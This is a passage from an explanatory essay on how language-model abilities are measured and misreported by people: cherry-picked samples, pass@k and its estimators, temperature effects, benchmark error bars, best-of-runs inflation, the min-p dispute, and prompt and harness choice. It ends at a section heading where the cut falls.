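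Some testers were more careful. One interviewer had GPT-3 play Stephen Hawking and asked it physics questions, stating that each reply was the first one generated unless marked otherwise. A later correction noted that, at the time, AI Dungeon took the opening reply in the mode the interviewer had used from GPT-2, an older and weaker model. Anyone who judged GPT-3 by an opening reply in that mode was therefore judging GPT-2. If the blarg exchange took place in that mode, GPT-2 may have written the answer.

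### Tests chosen because the model failed

Critics of GPT-3 selected their examples too. Marcus and Davis (2020) published 157 tests in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. In most of them, GPT-3 had to continue a description of an everyday situation. In one, you add a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers.

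OpenAI had refused them access, so they first tried their prompts in AI Dungeon, and a colleague with access ran the final tests. They dropped every prompt that AI Dungeon answered reasonably and did not record how many they dropped. They disclosed this and called their totals "essentially meaningless".

Such a filter can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model answers half of the prompts well 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, for an average of 60%. A tester tries each prompt once and drops those with a good answer, which leaves 10% of the easier prompts and 70% of the harder ones. When the tester tries the remaining prompts again, the model succeeds (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3)/0.8, or 37.5%, of the time. The filter causes this drop, even though the model hasn't changed and the tester reports every result of the second round.

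Testing a new model only on prompts that an older one failed can also make the new model look better than it is. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander took six prompts that GPT-3 had failed in 2020 and gave them to a newer version, which answered four correctly, one questionably and one wrongly. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, replied that such a test can only detect improvement, not deterioration. Even an unchanged model can appear to improve, because if it answers each prompt well half the time, at random, it will get about three of its six old failures right on a second try.

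Davis and Marcus reran the whole set, reduced to 80 examples, on the newer version, which succeeded on 50% of them, compared with 45% of the tests in 2020. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. Some answers were worse. In 2020, GPT-3 correctly continued with "seven" when asked how many frogs are on a log if there are six, two leave and three join, but the newer version answered 5.

### Bad prompts and temperature zero

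A tester can also hide an ability by using a bad prompt or an unsuitable temperature. In *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, a forum discussion about how easily GPT-3's users could fool themselves, the writer Gwern roughly estimated the size of both errors. Cherry-picking can make a model that answers well once in a hundred tries look as if it always does, and bad prompting and sampling can make a model that nearly always answers well do so less than once in a billion tries.

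At temperature zero, a model always picks the most likely token, so if a prompt makes a wrong word slightly more likely than the right one, the model gives the wrong answer every time. The same model might nearly always be right at a temperature of 1 with ranking, in which a program draws several samples and returns the one it scores highest. Gwern said this had happened with some of the errors that critics were sharing. Another participant replied that ranking is a different algorithm, so results with and without it come from different systems.

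The cookie question shows how the prompt can affect the answer. A user asked GPT-3, again playing Stephen Hawking, how many cookies were on three plates with one cookie each, and the Hawking character said eight. GPT-3 then wrote the questioner's next line, in which the questioner politely corrected Hawking and gave the right answer, three. The model could produce the right answer, but in this sample it gave that answer to the questioner instead of Hawking.

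Marcus and Davis ran nearly all their prompts at temperatures of zero and 0.7, so their list allows a small check of Gwern's point. In the first 43 tests on the list, the model succeeded in 13 of 22 at temperature zero but only 2 of 21 at 0.7, so temperature zero did not hide the model's ability on these prompts.

The filter may explain part of the difference. AI Dungeon sampled its replies at random by default, so the filter removed prompts that GPT-3 tended to answer well when sampled. It was less likely to remove prompts that GPT-3 answered well only at temperature zero. The list doesn't refute Gwern, because one sample per prompt can't show how many good answers there would be in a hundred.

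### The chance of at least one correct answer

The effect of repeated attempts follows from a short calculation. Let $p$ be the probability that one sample is correct. A sample is then wrong with probability $1-p$, and $k$ independent samples are all wrong with probability $(1-p)^k$. The probability that at least one is correct is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that is right 2% of the time has a 64% chance of at least one correct answer in 50 tries. Guessing at random among four options gives a 90% chance in eight tries. A single correct answer to a multiple-choice question, reported without the number of samples drawn, is therefore almost no evidence that the model can do better than guessing.

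Repeated attempts also weaken the tests with altered problems. In the earlier invented example, a reasoner answered an altered question correctly 80% of the time and a reciter 10%, a likelihood ratio of 8. With ten tries each, the reasoner almost certainly gets at least one correct answer, and the reciter does 65% of the time. The ratio falls to about 1.5, so at least one correct answer in ten tries raises the probability of reasoning from 50% to only 61%.

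In practice nobody knows $p$, so testers estimate pass@k from a larger number of samples. Suppose a model has answered a question $n$ times and $c$ of the answers are correct. The standard estimator, which Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models*, also use, is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator counts the ways to choose $k$ of the $n$ samples, and the numerator counts the ways to choose only wrong ones. With ten samples, two of them correct, there are 252 groups of five, and 56 of them contain no correct answer. The estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78.

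A simpler method is to estimate $p$ as 2/10 and put it into the first formula, but this gives only 0.67, and its estimates are too low on average. For example, if a model answers five times and is right once, the simpler method again gives 0.67, even though at least one of the five samples was correct. The standard estimator gives 1 in this case and 0 when all five are wrong, and the average of these values over many repetitions is exactly the true pass@5.

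The calculation has to be done for each question separately and then averaged. If a model is right half the time on every question, its pass@10 is 99.9%. If it is always right on half the questions and never on the others, its average accuracy is the same, but its pass@10 is 50%.

### The chance that every answer is correct

Someone who relies on a model without checking its answers needs a different figure, the probability that all $k$ samples are correct, which is $p^k$. The gap between the two figures widens quickly as $k$ grows.

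| Correct in one sample | At least one of 8 correct | All 8 correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | almost 0% |
| 25% | 90% | 0.002% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 80% | almost 100% | 17% |
| 95% | almost 100% | 66% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 92% |

A model that is right 80% of the time will almost certainly produce at least one correct answer in eight tries, but it will get all eight right only about one time in six. The first probability, called pass@8, is useful to a developer with an automatic check that will pick out the correct sample. For a patient asking about a drug dose, the chance of a wrong answer matters more.

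Le and colleagues warn that a very large $k$ gives flawed reasoning more chances to reach the correct answer by luck, and they recommend values between 2 and 32. But whether 32 is moderate depends on how many possible answers a question has. Their tests include GPQA Diamond, whose science questions have four options, so random guessing would have a pass@32 of 99.99%. On a mathematics problem with a thousand possible answers, it would reach only 3%.

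### How success on one question varies with temperature

The probability $p$ depends on the temperature as well as on the model and the question. Suppose a model answers a question in 20 steps, each with one right and one wrong option, and the right option always scores six points higher. A second question has the same 20 steps plus one where the wrong option scores one point higher. At temperature $T$, the model gets each of the 20 shared steps right with probability $1/(1+e^{-6/T})$ and the extra step with probability $1/(1+e^{1/T})$. It must get every step right to answer correctly.

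| Temperature | Success on the first question | Success on the second question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | almost 100% | 12% |
| 1 | 95% | 26% |
| 2 | 38% | 14% |
| 4 | 2% | 1% |

Raising the temperature can only lower accuracy on the first question. The second question requires some randomness, because otherwise the model always takes the wrong option at the extra step, but too much causes errors in the other 20 steps. Ten samples at a temperature of 1 include a correct answer 95% of the time, while every sample at temperature zero is wrong.

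In this example, choosing correctly at 20 steps in a row is good evidence of ability, since coin flips would get them all right only about once in a million tries. Getting the extra step right is weaker evidence, because the model does so only when the temperature makes it take its second choice.

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured such curves for four openly released models with up to about 20 billion parameters. They used programming tasks, mathematics problems and questions about what characters in a story believe. For most questions they drew about 1,500 samples at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, from as low as 0.075 to as high as 4.2, and a program graded the answers.

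Nearly all questions fit one of the two patterns in the table. As temperature increased, the success rate either started at 100% at temperature zero and fell, or started at 0%, rose to a single peak and then fell. In the second pattern, the peak was often very close to temperature zero. These questions were typically easy, and the models needed only a little randomness to move off a wrong first choice. A test at temperature zero would have marked all of them as failures, which supports Gwern's point.

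The evidence for a single peak is weaker than the smooth curves suggest, because the fitting method allows only one peak. Orly and colleagues say that few questions deviated from the pattern, and that most deviations could be statistical noise. They also didn't sample at temperature zero, but inferred that success there must be 0% or 100%, since a model without randomness always gives the same answer.

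Orly and colleagues excluded questions that a model solved in fewer than one sample in a thousand at its best temperature, because the data were too sparse to fit a curve. They also turned off the Qwen models' long chains of thought for the mathematics and story questions, so the curves may look different for reasoning models.

Their results also imply that the best temperature depends on the number of samples. They define the hardness of a question as the number of samples needed for a 63% chance of success, which is about 50 for a question the model answers correctly 2% of the time. With 50 samples, the temperature matters most for questions of about that hardness, because the model will solve much easier ones at almost any reasonable temperature and much harder ones at none. Spreading the samples over several temperatures did about 10% better than any one fixed temperature for at least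 some numbers of samples, but its advantage over a single temperature tuned to the number of samples was much smaller. A pass@k figure measured at one arbitrary temperature can understate what the model would achieve at a better one.

### When a rare success is evidence

One success in a thousand attempts can be worthless or very impressive, depending on how likely it was to happen by luck. If a guess is right with probability $g$, then $k$ guesses include a correct one with a probability of at most $kg$. For a four-option question, this limit reaches 1 after four guesses and is no longer informative. A whole-number answer between 0 and 999 is harder to guess, but a thousand random guesses still find it 63% of the time. A long proof is so unlikely to result from random choices that even a billion attempts would still have very little chance of producing one.

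Repeated sampling also requires a way to find the correct answers among the wrong ones. Suppose one sample in a thousand is correct, and a checker accepts every correct answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 samples, it accepts 100 correct answers and 999 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the accepted answers are correct. Drawing more samples doesn't raise this percentage, because both numbers grow in proportion. Automatic tests for programs and formal proof checkers can have very low error rates, while a model judge may accept many wrong answers.

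We also need to know the number of attempts, including those on other problems. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reported that Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged failed attempts on other major problems, but that the company had not disclosed how many. Ten successes in 20 attempts would suggest a much higher chance of solving the next problem than ten in 2,000.

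The mathematician Terence Tao made a similar complaint in a 2026 lecture: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) quote him in *FrontierMath Erdős* and add that announced solutions are a numerator without a denominator. Without knowing how many attempts failed, nobody can calculate a success rate. But the missing count doesn't make a correct proof any less correct, or show that the model recited it.

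### FrontierMath Erdős

Adamczewski, who works at Epoch AI, and Bloom, the mathematician who corrected the claim about GPT-5 and the Erdős problems, built a benchmark intended to meet all these conditions. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the problems still open in August 2026, looking for the most interesting and difficult ones. An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A separate program then checks that the submission proves exactly the stated conjecture and that every step is valid.

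Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models, each given one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems (3%), and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch made additional attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying set-ups, and reported them separately. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at least once.

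| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The larger budget probably contributed at least as much as the extra attempts to the rise from two solved problems to five. Astra solved the first two problems in every attempt, so one attempt was enough. Every successful attempt at the other three cost more than $300, which exceeded the benchmark's limit.

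Astra also made 172 unsuccessful attempts across most of the remaining problems, usually two to five on each. These failures are weak evidence about any single problem, since a model with a 50% success rate fails three times in a row one time in eight. Together, they show that such successes are still uncommon at these budgets.

Epoch spent over $220,000 on all the attempts, but the cheapest successful attempts, one for each of the five problems, cost less than $1,600 in total. Someone who reported only those successes could truthfully say that a model had solved five important open problems for less than $1,600, while leaving out more than 99% of the spending.

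Adamczewski and Bloom report that Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an automated system on 353 formal statements covering a broader set of Erdős problems and resolved nine, or 2.5%. This is close to Astra's 3%, but the two rates are hard to compare. The 353 statements were the ones volunteers had already formalized, and they included variants and parts of problems that may have been much easier than Bloom's selection.

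The Lean check makes false successes very unlikely, but it can't guarantee that the formal statement expresses the original problem. Language models translated 18 of the 68 conjectures into Lean, and Bloom reviewed the translations. False failures are more of a concern, because a model could find a correct argument but run out of money before formalizing it. For another Erdős problem, an OpenAI model produced an 18-page proof, and the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to build up a known result missing from Lean's library. The 3% figure may therefore understate Astra's mathematical ability.

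The five solutions are strong evidence that Astra did not recite complete proofs, because nobody knew of a solution to any of the 68 problems in August 2026. But Adamczewski and Bloom accept that a small change to an existing method may solve even a famous problem, so mathematicians will have to read the proofs to decide how much in them is new.

The benchmark will lose this advantage as solutions appear. According to its web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of the problems by October 29, 2026, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. Later models may have been trained on those proofs. Epoch can leave out problems solved before a model's training data ends, which keeps the comparison fair but makes the set smaller.

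### Whether training adds new reasoning

Large values of $k$ are also central to a dispute about reasoning models. Reinforcement learning helps turn a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into a reasoning model, and it clearly raises accuracy on a single try. It is less clear whether the trained model can solve problems the base model couldn't, or only finds the same solutions more often.

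Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning over many samples. They concluded that the base models already contained all of the trained models' reasoning paths. Training made some correct paths more likely but could remove others, so a base model with enough tries could match or outperform its trained version.

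Two invented problems show how this can happen. The base model solves the first 10% of the time and the second 2% of the time, while the trained model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. With one sample per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 6%. With 200 samples per problem, the trained model still solves only the first, for an average of 50%, but the base model reaches 99%.

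Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, objected that pass@k counts a correct answer even when the steps leading to it are wrong. They proposed CoT-Pass@K, which requires both a correct answer and a correct chain of thought. If a share $q$ of a model's correct answers have sound steps, the formula becomes

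$$1 - (1 - pq)^k$$

Suppose the base model gets the second problem right in 2% of attempts, but only a tenth of those correct answers have sound steps and the rest are luck. Its pass@200 is 98%, but it has only a 33% chance of producing a sound solution in 200 tries. If nine in ten of its correct answers were sound, that chance would be 97%. Wen and colleagues conclude that training does encourage correct reasoning, and that ordinary pass@k did not show this.

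The objection is strongest for problems with short answers, such as whole numbers, which flawed reasoning can reach by accident. It is weaker for programs that must pass a thorough set of tests. The stricter measure also depends on judging the steps correctly. Reading thousands of chains of thought by hand is impractical, so the judge is usually another language model, which may accept flawed steps or reject sound ones.

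Neither measure settles how many attempts a model can need and still be said to have an ability. The formula that turns scores into probabilities gives every token some chance at any temperature above zero, so in that sense a base model "contains" every possible text, including proofs nobody has found yet. The claim that a reasoning path is already present in the base model is therefore informative only with a limit on the number of samples. A solution that turns up once in 200 samples is within reach, but one that would take 10<sup>30</sup> samples is not. A training method that made the second kind of solution common would in practice have added an ability.

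The training method helps explain why its gains may stay within the base model's range. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the model learns from its own samples, so a problem it never solves gives it no successful example to reinforce. With eight samples per problem, the number Le and colleagues use, all eight will be wrong 85% of the time on a problem with a 2% success rate, so the model learns least from the hardest problems.

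Changes to the training may widen the range of problems a model can solve. The 2026 paper claims in its title that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can do this. It tests whether the trained model can solve problems that the base model couldn't solve with the same large number of samples. Le and colleagues had a language model reword each training problem in three ways, which made it more likely that some samples were right and others wrong. Average pass@32 for two small Qwen models rose by more than 4 percentage points over standard training. Because this gain is over another training method, it doesn't by itself show that the models can now solve problems that the base models couldn't.

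Temperature also complicates the comparison. Training makes a model's answers less varied, so at the same temperature its samples may cover fewer approaches than the base model's. Orly and colleagues' results suggest that the best temperature differs between models and changes with the number of samples. A base model that overtakes its trained version at $k = 200$ may do so partly because the shared temperature suits it better. A fair comparison would tune the temperature for each model and each value of $k$.

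## Chance variation and selective reporting in benchmark scores

A benchmark score averages over many questions, so one lucky answer matters less than it does in a single exchange. But scores still vary by chance, so a developer can run a test several times and report the best run, much as GPT-3's users kept the best reply.

### Two sources of variation

Suppose a model takes a test of 30 questions. It always gets ten of them right and ten wrong, and on the other ten it is right half the time. Its average score is 50%, but each run depends on ten coin flips. The number of those ten it gets right has a variance of 10 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5, and a standard deviation of 1.6 questions, or 5.3 percentage points. Two runs will differ by at least two questions, or nearly 7 points, about half the time.

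The choice of questions also matters, because another 30 might have been easier. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as random draws from an infinite pool. The standard error, SE, is the standard deviation a score would have if somebody repeated the test with new questions each time:

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\text{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions and $x$ is the model's chance of answering a given question correctly. $\text{Var}(x)$ measures how much that chance differs between questions, and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]$ is the average variance of a single answer to a fixed question. In the example these are 1/6 and 1/12. The choice of questions contributes a standard deviation of 7.5 points and the sampling of answers contributes 5.3. The variances add, so the standard error is 9.1 points. A 95% confidence interval extends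 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so a score of 50% on this test is compatible with a true ability anywhere from 32% to 68%.

The smaller figure, 5.3, is the right one for predicting whether the model will repeat its score on the same test, while 9.1 is right for judging how well it handles problems of this kind. Extra runs help much less with that judgment, because averaging ten runs reduces the standard error only from 9.1 to 7.6 points.

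Greedy decoding removes run-to-run variation but doesn't make the score more informative. Each of the ten uncertain questions now gets the same answer every time. If half of those answers are right, the choice of questions alone accounts for the full 9.1 points, and repeating the run won't reduce them. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, partly for this reason and partly because it can change the average score.

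For answers marked right or wrong, a tester can estimate the standard error from one run as $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$, where $s$ is the fraction answered correctly and $n$ is the number of questions. The formula is only reliable when $n$ is large. For example, it gives a perfect score a standard error of zero, but a model that is right 95% of the time will answer all the questions on a 30-question test correctly about one time in five. The formula also can't be used to detect recitation, because a model that has memorized a benchmark will get a high score with a very small standard error.

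### Comparing models and grouping questions

Suppose model A answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and model B answers 670. If they took separate tests, the standard error of the 3-point difference would be 2.1 points, and chance could easily explain it. But if they answered the same questions, a tester can compare them question by question. Say both are right on 640, only A is right on 60 and only B on 30. The models get the same result on the other 910 questions, and the standard error of the difference falls to 0.9 points. The difference is then more than three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

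Miller calls the gain in precision from such a paired comparison "free" because it needs no extra questions. The comparison does require the result for each question, but most benchmark tables give only totals.

Questions that share a passage or template need the opposite correction. Tests that change the numbers in school mathematics problems, for example, might have 100 templates and 50 versions of each. If a model that solves one version always solves the other 49, the 5,000 questions contain only as much information as 100. At a score of 50%, the standard error is then 5 points, while the simple formula gives 0.7.

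Miller corrects for this by adding up how far the scores within each group rise and fall together. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the corrected standard error for an Anthropic model was 1.34 points, three times the uncorrected one. On MGSM, which has the same problems in several languages, the correction raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

Miller also calculates that, under plausible assumptions, a test needs about 970 independent questions to detect a 3-point difference between two models 80% of the time. With 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, the smallest difference detectable at the same 80% rate is 13.2 points if each model answers each question once, and 7.5 points if each answers ten times.

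### The best of several runs

Reporting the best run raises a score even when the model doesn't change. The table gives the expected best score for the 30-question model and for a test ten times as long with the same mix of questions.

| Runs | Best score, 30 questions | Best score, 300 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 53% | 51% |
| 5 | 56% | 52% |
| 10 | 58% | 53% |
| 100 | 63% | 54% |

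On the short test, the best of ten runs scores about 8 points above the average. Pass@10 would raise the score more, to 67%, because it takes the best of ten samples separately for each question. But readers can tell from the name "pass@10" how the score was produced, while the best of ten runs looks like an ordinary score.

A developer can inflate a score in the same way without intending to, by trying ten prompts, temperatures or saved versions of a model and keeping the one with the highest score. This happens even if all ten are equally good.

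### Claimed gains in reasoning

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested how many published gains would survive repeated runs. They first ran nine small models 20 times on three mathematics benchmarks, changing only the seed, the number that starts the pseudo-random draws. One benchmark, AIME'24, consists of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME competition, so each problem is worth 3.3 points.

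They describe the standard deviation across seeds as 5 to 15 points. Independent answers to 30 questions can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points, so the upper figure must be something else, perhaps the difference between the best and worst runs. In their main results, the standard deviations on AIME'24 are at most 8.9 points and typically about 5, close to the invented example.

Changing the temperature moved some scores by up to 15 points. Moving a model to different hardware changed its AIME'24 score by up to 8 points. Part of that change is probably chance, since five averages over ten seeds each would typically span 3 to 6 points anyway. Cutting off long answers lowered scores, as did leaving out the prompt format a model was trained on.

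Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-tested published models on one standard set-up. The table shows each model's average score over ten seeds and the standard deviation across those runs, for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 and four models that other groups had trained from it with reinforcement learning.

| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill (starting model) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
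| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but Open-RS1 did no better than its starting model. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR improved robustly.

That verdict is somewhat too harsh, because it judges an average of ten runs by the spread of single runs. The standard error of a ten-run average is about 3.2 times smaller than that spread. STILL-3's gain of 6.0 points on AIME'24 is about 2.6 times the standard error of the difference, so lucky seeds probably don't explain it. But the gain shrank to 1.7 points on the following year's problems, which suggests that it was largely specific to the 30 questions in AIME'24.

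The same pattern is stronger in LIMR, a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 10 points higher than its starting model on AIME'24 but about 1 point lower on AIME'25. Either overfitting to the older, more familiar problems or an unlucky choice of questions would explain this.

Reinforcement learning clearly helped some models that had not already learned from R1's worked solutions. Training on such solutions also gave large gains that carried over to AIME'25. OpenThinker, trained this way, scored 30.5% on AIME'24 and 26.0% on AIME'25, compared with 12.3% and 7.3% for the model it came from.

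Newer work still finds such variation. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), one model scored between 20.4% and 23.3% on AIME'25 over six evaluations. Several studies from 2026 also measure variation between training runs, which repeated testing of a single trained model misses. Each training run has a seed that sets the order of the data and some of the starting weights. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares training runs that differed only in this seed, using greedy decoding. The scores varied roughly twice as much as the usual error bar would suggest.

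Variation between training runs can change a conclusion. In *Outcome-Routed Distillation and Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a new training method appeared to leave mathematics scores intact, because chance could explain the drop of 1.5 points. A second training run with a different seed gave a statistically significant drop of 4.0 points. The method's gain of about 18 points in using software tools appeared in both runs. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports a spread of about 2 points among three nearly identical training runs, well below the 5.4-point gain it claims on a set of programming tasks, though three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

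Anyone who claims that a training method improves reasoning needs to account for chance differences between training runs, because the claim is about what the method would do in the next run. A developer who is only choosing between two finished models can ignore those differences.

### The min-p dispute

The dispute over min-p, a rule for choosing the next token, shows how several kinds of selection can combine in one paper. At high temperatures, the text eventually turns into nonsense, so most software removes unlikely tokens before sampling. The common top-p rule keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a set total, such as 90%. Min-p instead drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's.

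In *Turning Up the Heat*, Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) compare top-p and min-p sampling on a sentence about rainbows that ends in "the refraction, reflection, and dispersion of". The model gives "light" a probability of 98.3% at a temperature of 1, but only 34.4% at a temperature of 3. At the higher temperature, top-p raises this to only 38.2%, while min-p raises it to 80.9% by removing every candidate except "light" and "sunlight". When no continuation stands out, min-p keeps many more candidates.

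They claimed that min-p improved both the quality and the diversity of text, especially at high temperatures. The paper was the 18th highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference, which selected it for an oral presentation. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined its evidence in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and concluded that it didn't support the claim. In a blog post of the same title, Schaeffer says this work began with a doctoral student who had spent three months trying to improve on min-p, and who came to feel that he could make any sampling method win by choosing which results to present.

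#### The human ratings

In the original study, 54 participants rated stories for quality and diversity from 1 to 10. The study compared samplers at three temperatures, each with a "low diversity" and a "high diversity" setting. Nguyen and colleagues reported that min-p scored higher than top-p in all settings, citing a statistically significant result.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that a third of the collected scores, those for basic sampling with no cut-off, were missing from the paper. The test that gave a significant result had also pooled every setting, including one in which top-p kept only the top 10% of probability. With so few words to choose from, top-p produced stories that were nearly alike, and their diversity ratings were between 1.8 and 2.4. An average that includes this setting can favour min-p even if the samplers are equally good elsewhere.

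Schaeffer and colleagues therefore tested the high-diversity settings separately, comparing min-p with each of the other two samplers on both ratings at each temperature. Of the 12 comparisons, 5 were significant at the 5% level. But 12 independent tests on samplers that don't differ have a 46% chance of producing at least one significant result. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. Only one comparison remained significant after the correction.

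This refutes the claim that min-p was consistently better, but it doesn't show that the samplers were equal. Min-p had the higher average in all 12 comparisons, and five significant results are more than chance would usually produce, although the tests share participants and so aren't independent. In the low-diversity settings, min-p scored lower than basic sampling on both ratings at temperatures of 1 and 2.

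Both analyses have a more basic weakness, which is that every participant rated the same three stories for each setting. The tests measure variation between readers but not between sets of stories from the same sampler, so even a very significant result could mean only that one set of stories turned out well. This is the same problem as with grouped questions, with one group per setting. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the diversity scores are point estimates based on three samples.

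#### Benchmarks and tuning

On benchmarks, Nguyen and colleagues compared samplers at fixed temperatures. The table gives some of their results for Mistral 7B, a small open model.

| Temperature | GPQA, top-p | GPQA, min-p | GSM8K, top-p | GSM8K, min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.0% | 29.2% | 36.1% | 35.2% |
| 1 | 25.0% | 25.9% | 27.7% | 30.9% |
| 1.5 | 24.8% | 28.1% | 0.7% | 18.4% |
| 2 | 6.5% | 26.3% | 0% | 6.2% |
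| 3 | 0.5% | 24.6% | 0% | 0% |

The large gaps on GPQA at high temperatures are weaker evidence than they look, because random guessing scores 25%. Min-p kept the model coherent enough to name an option, but its answers were no more accurate than guesses. GSM8K is better evidence, since its answers are numbers, which are hard to guess. Min-p clearly helped there at a temperature of 1.5, but the model scored only about half of what it did with either sampler at 0.7.

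Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether min-p could score higher than other samplers when each had the same amount of tuning. They ran 18 models on GSM8K at 31 temperatures, with six cut-offs for each sampler that has one. They then drew equal numbers of settings for each sampler at random and compared the best scores, because a sampler with more tries has more chances of a lucky result. The samplers scored about the same with 15 of the models, and top-p scored higher with the other three. Nguyen and colleagues objected that the prompts had the wrong format for most models. A second run with the standard format gave nearly the same results, except that min-p scored higher with two of Google's Gemma models.

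The two sides were partly answering different questions. The best scores mostly come at low temperatures, where Nguyen and colleagues agree that min-p makes little difference. Min-p could therefore only match other samplers' best scores and still help someone who has to use a high temperature. The tuning experiment also measured only accuracy, so it can't rule out that min-p gives more varied correct answers, as Nguyen and colleagues report from a separate comparison.

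#### The judge scores and the reply

The original paper also used a model judge to compare each sampler's creative writing with that of basic sampling, and reported win rates of 52.01% for min-p and 50.07% for top-p. Schaeffer and colleagues found that each sampler had a second score at another cut-off, 50.14% for min-p and 50.43% for top-p. The paper had reported the higher score for min-p and the lower one for top-p. The opposite choice would have put top-p ahead. Min-p had also received about twice as much tuning as top-p and ten times as much as basic sampling.

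Nguyen and colleagues revised the paper in response. They restored the missing ratings, changed top-p's win rate to 50.43%, and withdrew a claim, based on a search with many false positives, that 54,000 software repositories used min-p. They kept their conclusion, defending fixed temperatures as the way people use models and citing independent tests that found advantages for min-p at medium and high temperatures.

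Min-p's developers ran a second human study with different settings and longer stories, and say it reinforced their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues read the same data as further evidence against min-p, because min-p led mainly in conditions where every sampler performed below its own best. They also believe that one of min-p's averages, printed as 7.80, should be 5.80.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the original one, namely that min-p can keep text coherent at temperatures where other samplers produce incoherent text. Nobody has shown that it gives better results to a user who is free to lower the temperature.

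### Favourable prompts and test software

The prompt is another setting that a developer can choose after seeing the scores. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, measured its effect on six embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a program can search for similar texts. They ran each model on 11 tasks with about 40 reasonable prompts per task and compared the results with public leaderboard scores.

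Most models' published scores were above their median scores across prompts. One model could rise from fifth place to third if it used its best prompts while the others kept their defaults. Any of the six could reach first place, but only if its rivals used their worst prompts, which no single developer could arrange on a public leaderboard.

Some published scores were too low because the default prompt suited the model badly, and a better prompt corrects them. To tell such a correction from luck, a developer can choose the prompt on one set of questions and report the score on another. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen tested only small models that don't write answers, so their figures may not apply to reasoning models.

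The harness, the software that passes a test to the model and collects its answers, can also affect the score. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran two models on AIME'24 with two harnesses and kept everything else the same. R1-Distill scored 26.6% with both, but s1.1 scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other. Each score is an average over only three seeds, so chance could explain much of the difference.

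In a task with many steps, the harness may also manage what the model remembers between steps, so scores can differ more from one harness to another. Suppose a model scores 60% on a large benchmark with a standard harness used for every company's models, and 97% with a harness that the model's developer designed for it.

Chance couldn't explain a gap of 37 points on a large benchmark, and neither score would be wrong. The higher one shows what the model can do with tools built for it, and the lower one can be compared with other models' scores on the same harness. Readers of an announcement that gave only the 97% couldn't tell how much of it depends on the harness. Since the model is the same in both tests, the example also shows that a low score on one harness isn't enough to conclude that a model lacks reasoning ability.

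### What a report should state

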